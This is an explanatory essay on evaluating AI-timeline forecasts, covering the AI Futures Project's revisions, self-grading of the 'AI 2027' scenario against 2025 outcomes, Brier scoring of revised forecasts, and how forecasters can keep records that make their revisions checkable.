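Readers of Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast can check how much one judgement call changed his date. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the gain programmers get from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. His other inputs to the simple uplift model require 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months at his rate and 15 at the survey's, so the choice made his date about six months later. Readers who disagree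 with it can use the survey's figure instead. Because Lifland's opinion influenced Kokotajlo's forecast, averaging that forecast with Lifland's own counts his opinion twice.

AI Futures Project also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting early automation. It argued that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one was coming, so it must count as evidence in favour that some do. The logic is right, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some researchers would predict early automation if it were coming by 2029, and an 80% chance that some would if it weren't. Hearing such predictions should then raise a 50% credence to only 54%, while hearing none should lower it to 20%. The group said it didn't put much weight on these claims, which seems right.

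### Forecasts that nobody can prove wrong

Three years without AGI can't refute a forecaster who gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years, but repeated forecasts can still be tested. If she makes the same forecast at the start of three successive three-year periods and AGI arrives in none of them, that outcome had a one-in-eight chance by her own estimates. A fourth miss would lower that chance to one in sixteen.

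The charge is fairer when nobody can tell whether the event has happened. *2025 in AI predictions*, which checks claims about that year, rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" as "mostly false", but cautions that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) as well as he could. The same review rates his prediction simply "false". His definition of AGI may be a poor one, but it made the prediction testable.

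Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but noted that it could take longer to judge if the company didn't quickly release its most powerful AI to the public. A forecast about events inside companies should say who will judge it and what evidence they will use. The AI Futures dates apply only if nobody slows AI development, so they also need an agreed definition of a slowdown. Otherwise, the forecasters could use any pause to excuse a missed date, and critics could ignore a real slowdown.

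### Checking *AI 2027* against 2025

The group did expose its scenario to being wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened:

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems (72% at the start) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
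| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For measurable quantities, a pace of progress of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. SWE-bench scores rose by 2.5 points instead of the scenario's 13, and dividing the first number by the second gives a pace of about 0.2. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

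The overall figure of about 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories to keep that subject from dominating. In August the group regraded the scenario and got 70–90%, having removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, which it disclosed. But removing a prediction that missed badly raises the average even if AI progress hasn't sped up, so the rise from 65% isn't a reliable measure of acceleration.

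Progress can also look slow because the graders have lowered their estimate of the starting point. One of them explained on Second Thoughts that this was the main reason for a 17% score on how much AI speeds up research software. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks the speed-up is 1.3 and predicts it will be 1.6 a year later. She then learns that it was really 1.1 at the start, and after a year it is 1.35. Measured from her old starting point, the speed-up has covered 17% of the predicted rise. Measured from the corrected one, it has risen by 0.25 instead of 0.3, which is 83% of the predicted pace. A reader needs both figures to judge when AGI will arrive, because the first shows how far progress is behind schedule and the second shows how fast it is moving.

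Forecasters who grade themselves may also be lenient on qualitative predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of theirs to be on pace, including one that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader thought that prediction deserved only a B, because the scenario never defined "frequently" and he had imagined daily or weekly retraining. He also asked how they could grade the size of the top company's lead without naming the company. Another reader pointed out that the scenario's claims about whether AI is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong.

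In August the group's worst miss was its prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI, as measured by a survey. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but forecasters rarely question a measure on which they did well. An outside grader using rules the group fixed in advance would remove some of this doubt.

### Scoring a forecast that moves

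The usual score for a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and 50% always scores 0.25. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Aidan McLau giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so his score is 0.6², or 0.36.

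A forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected Brier score by publishing the probability she actually believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she publishes 70%, and 0.25 if she publishes either 50% or 90%.

If she revises, scorers can average her Brier score over time, with each forecast counting for as long as it stood. The table compares three forecasters over four equal periods:

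| Forecasts | Average score if the event happens | Average score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 30%, 70%, 90% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.21 | 0.41 |

If the event happens, the forecaster in the second row scores better than the one who never revised, even though she reversed direction. She ties with the third forecaster, who never reversed. The direction of a revision doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how far each forecast was from the truth and for how long. A forecaster who reaches the right answer late therefore also gets a worse score.

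Averaging a forecaster's scores over time can reward publishing a probability the forecaster doesn't believe if the question can close early, as questions about AI arriving by a deadline can. Suppose a question covers two years and closes if AGI arrives. There is an even chance that AGI arrives at the end of the first year, and if it doesn't, everyone will know that it won't arrive in the second. The first year's score makes up the whole average if AGI arrives, but only half of it if AGI doesn't. A forecaster who believes 50% would then get the best expected score by publishing 67%. Scorers can remove this incentive by always averaging over both years and counting the time after an arrival as a perfect forecast.

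Scores can also correct a false impression of skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated consensus gives 90% and one forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine questions the consensus moves towards the bold forecaster, so he seems to be ahead of everyone else. But his average score is 0.196, which is worse than the consensus score of 0.180, because he loses more to the consensus on his one miss than he gains on the other nine questions. (Lewis adds the squared errors for "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles the numbers. On the scale used above, the scores are 0.098 and 0.090.)

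Nobody would notice this quickly. The chance that the first three questions all resolve in his favor is 73%, and the expected gap between the two scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 180 independent questions. People who criticized the November 2026 revision for coming late may well have been better forecasters than the AI Futures group, but being ahead on one question is very weak evidence of that.

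### Judging dates that haven't arrived

A forecaster who publishes a full distribution makes many claims with different deadlines, and readers can score some of them soon. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027. Each will get a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.01 if it hasn't arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. Their scores will be the same either way, although their medians are more than a year apart. November 2027 will be more useful for comparing them, because Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of arrival by then and Halstead gave less.

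Until such deadlines pass, critics often judge a timeline by the forecaster's predictions about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But a forecaster can expect fast progress on tests and still give a late date if she doubts that high scores mean human-level AI is close. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize. Fast progress on a benchmark is a reason to revise a date that depended on slow progress, but not if the forecaster expected high scores and did not treat them as a sign that human-level AI was close.

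Critics should therefore check the observations that a forecast date depends on. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether the scenario's rapid progress would begin in 2027. Until the date passes, a critic can make a stronger case that a particular input was wrong than that the date was.

### Records that help readers judge a revision

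Some of these disputes lasted longer because readers lacked a complete record. Forecasters can keep every published version online, with its date, the exact milestone and any assumptions. Outsiders can keep this record if necessary. titotal linked to an archived copy of the group's method, so anyone could still read it after the website changed.

Each entry should give a full probability distribution, or at least the probability of arrival by several fixed dates, so that readers can score the probabilities for the early dates as those dates pass.

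The forecaster should also say how much of each revision comes from new evidence, corrected mistakes, new definitions and reconsidered judgements. The size of each part can depend on the order in which she calculates them. For example, when Kokotajlo cut the required task length in April 2026, the change brought his date just over six months closer at his new doubling time, but would have brought it nearly nine months closer at his old one. Either order is acceptable if the forecaster says which she used.

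Fixed publication dates stop a forecaster from timing revisions to look best or publishing only when the news is dramatic. They also let readers know when she has reconsidered her forecast and kept it. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update every quarter. Going by the dates of its posts, that month's update came 92 days after the previous one, the next came 136 days later, and the November update came 86 days after that. The group took 136 days because it was busy with a policy proposal, but for several weeks readers couldn't know whether its views had changed.

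The most useful entry is a list of signs that would move the date in each direction, written before anyone knows the results. After the METR report in November 2026, Zvi asked forecasters who had changed their minds, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" A forecaster with such a list could answer him. For example, she might give a 42% chance to an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance to METR's 80% time horizon being above one month at the end of 2026. If the horizon is above one month, she will raise her 42% to 60%, and if it isn't, she will lower it to 30%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised estimates average to her present 42%. When the measurement arrives, readers can compare her revision with the one she promised.

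In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo came close to this by listing the measurements they would follow and the values that would match the scenario at the end of 2026, such as $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company. But they didn't say how far each result would move their dates, and they had two values for the time horizon. It was about three working weeks in the April 2025 model and about a year in a run of the newer model built to match the scenario's speed. A measured horizon of three months would be ahead of the scenario on one model and behind it on the other, so they would need to choose a model before the measurement came in.
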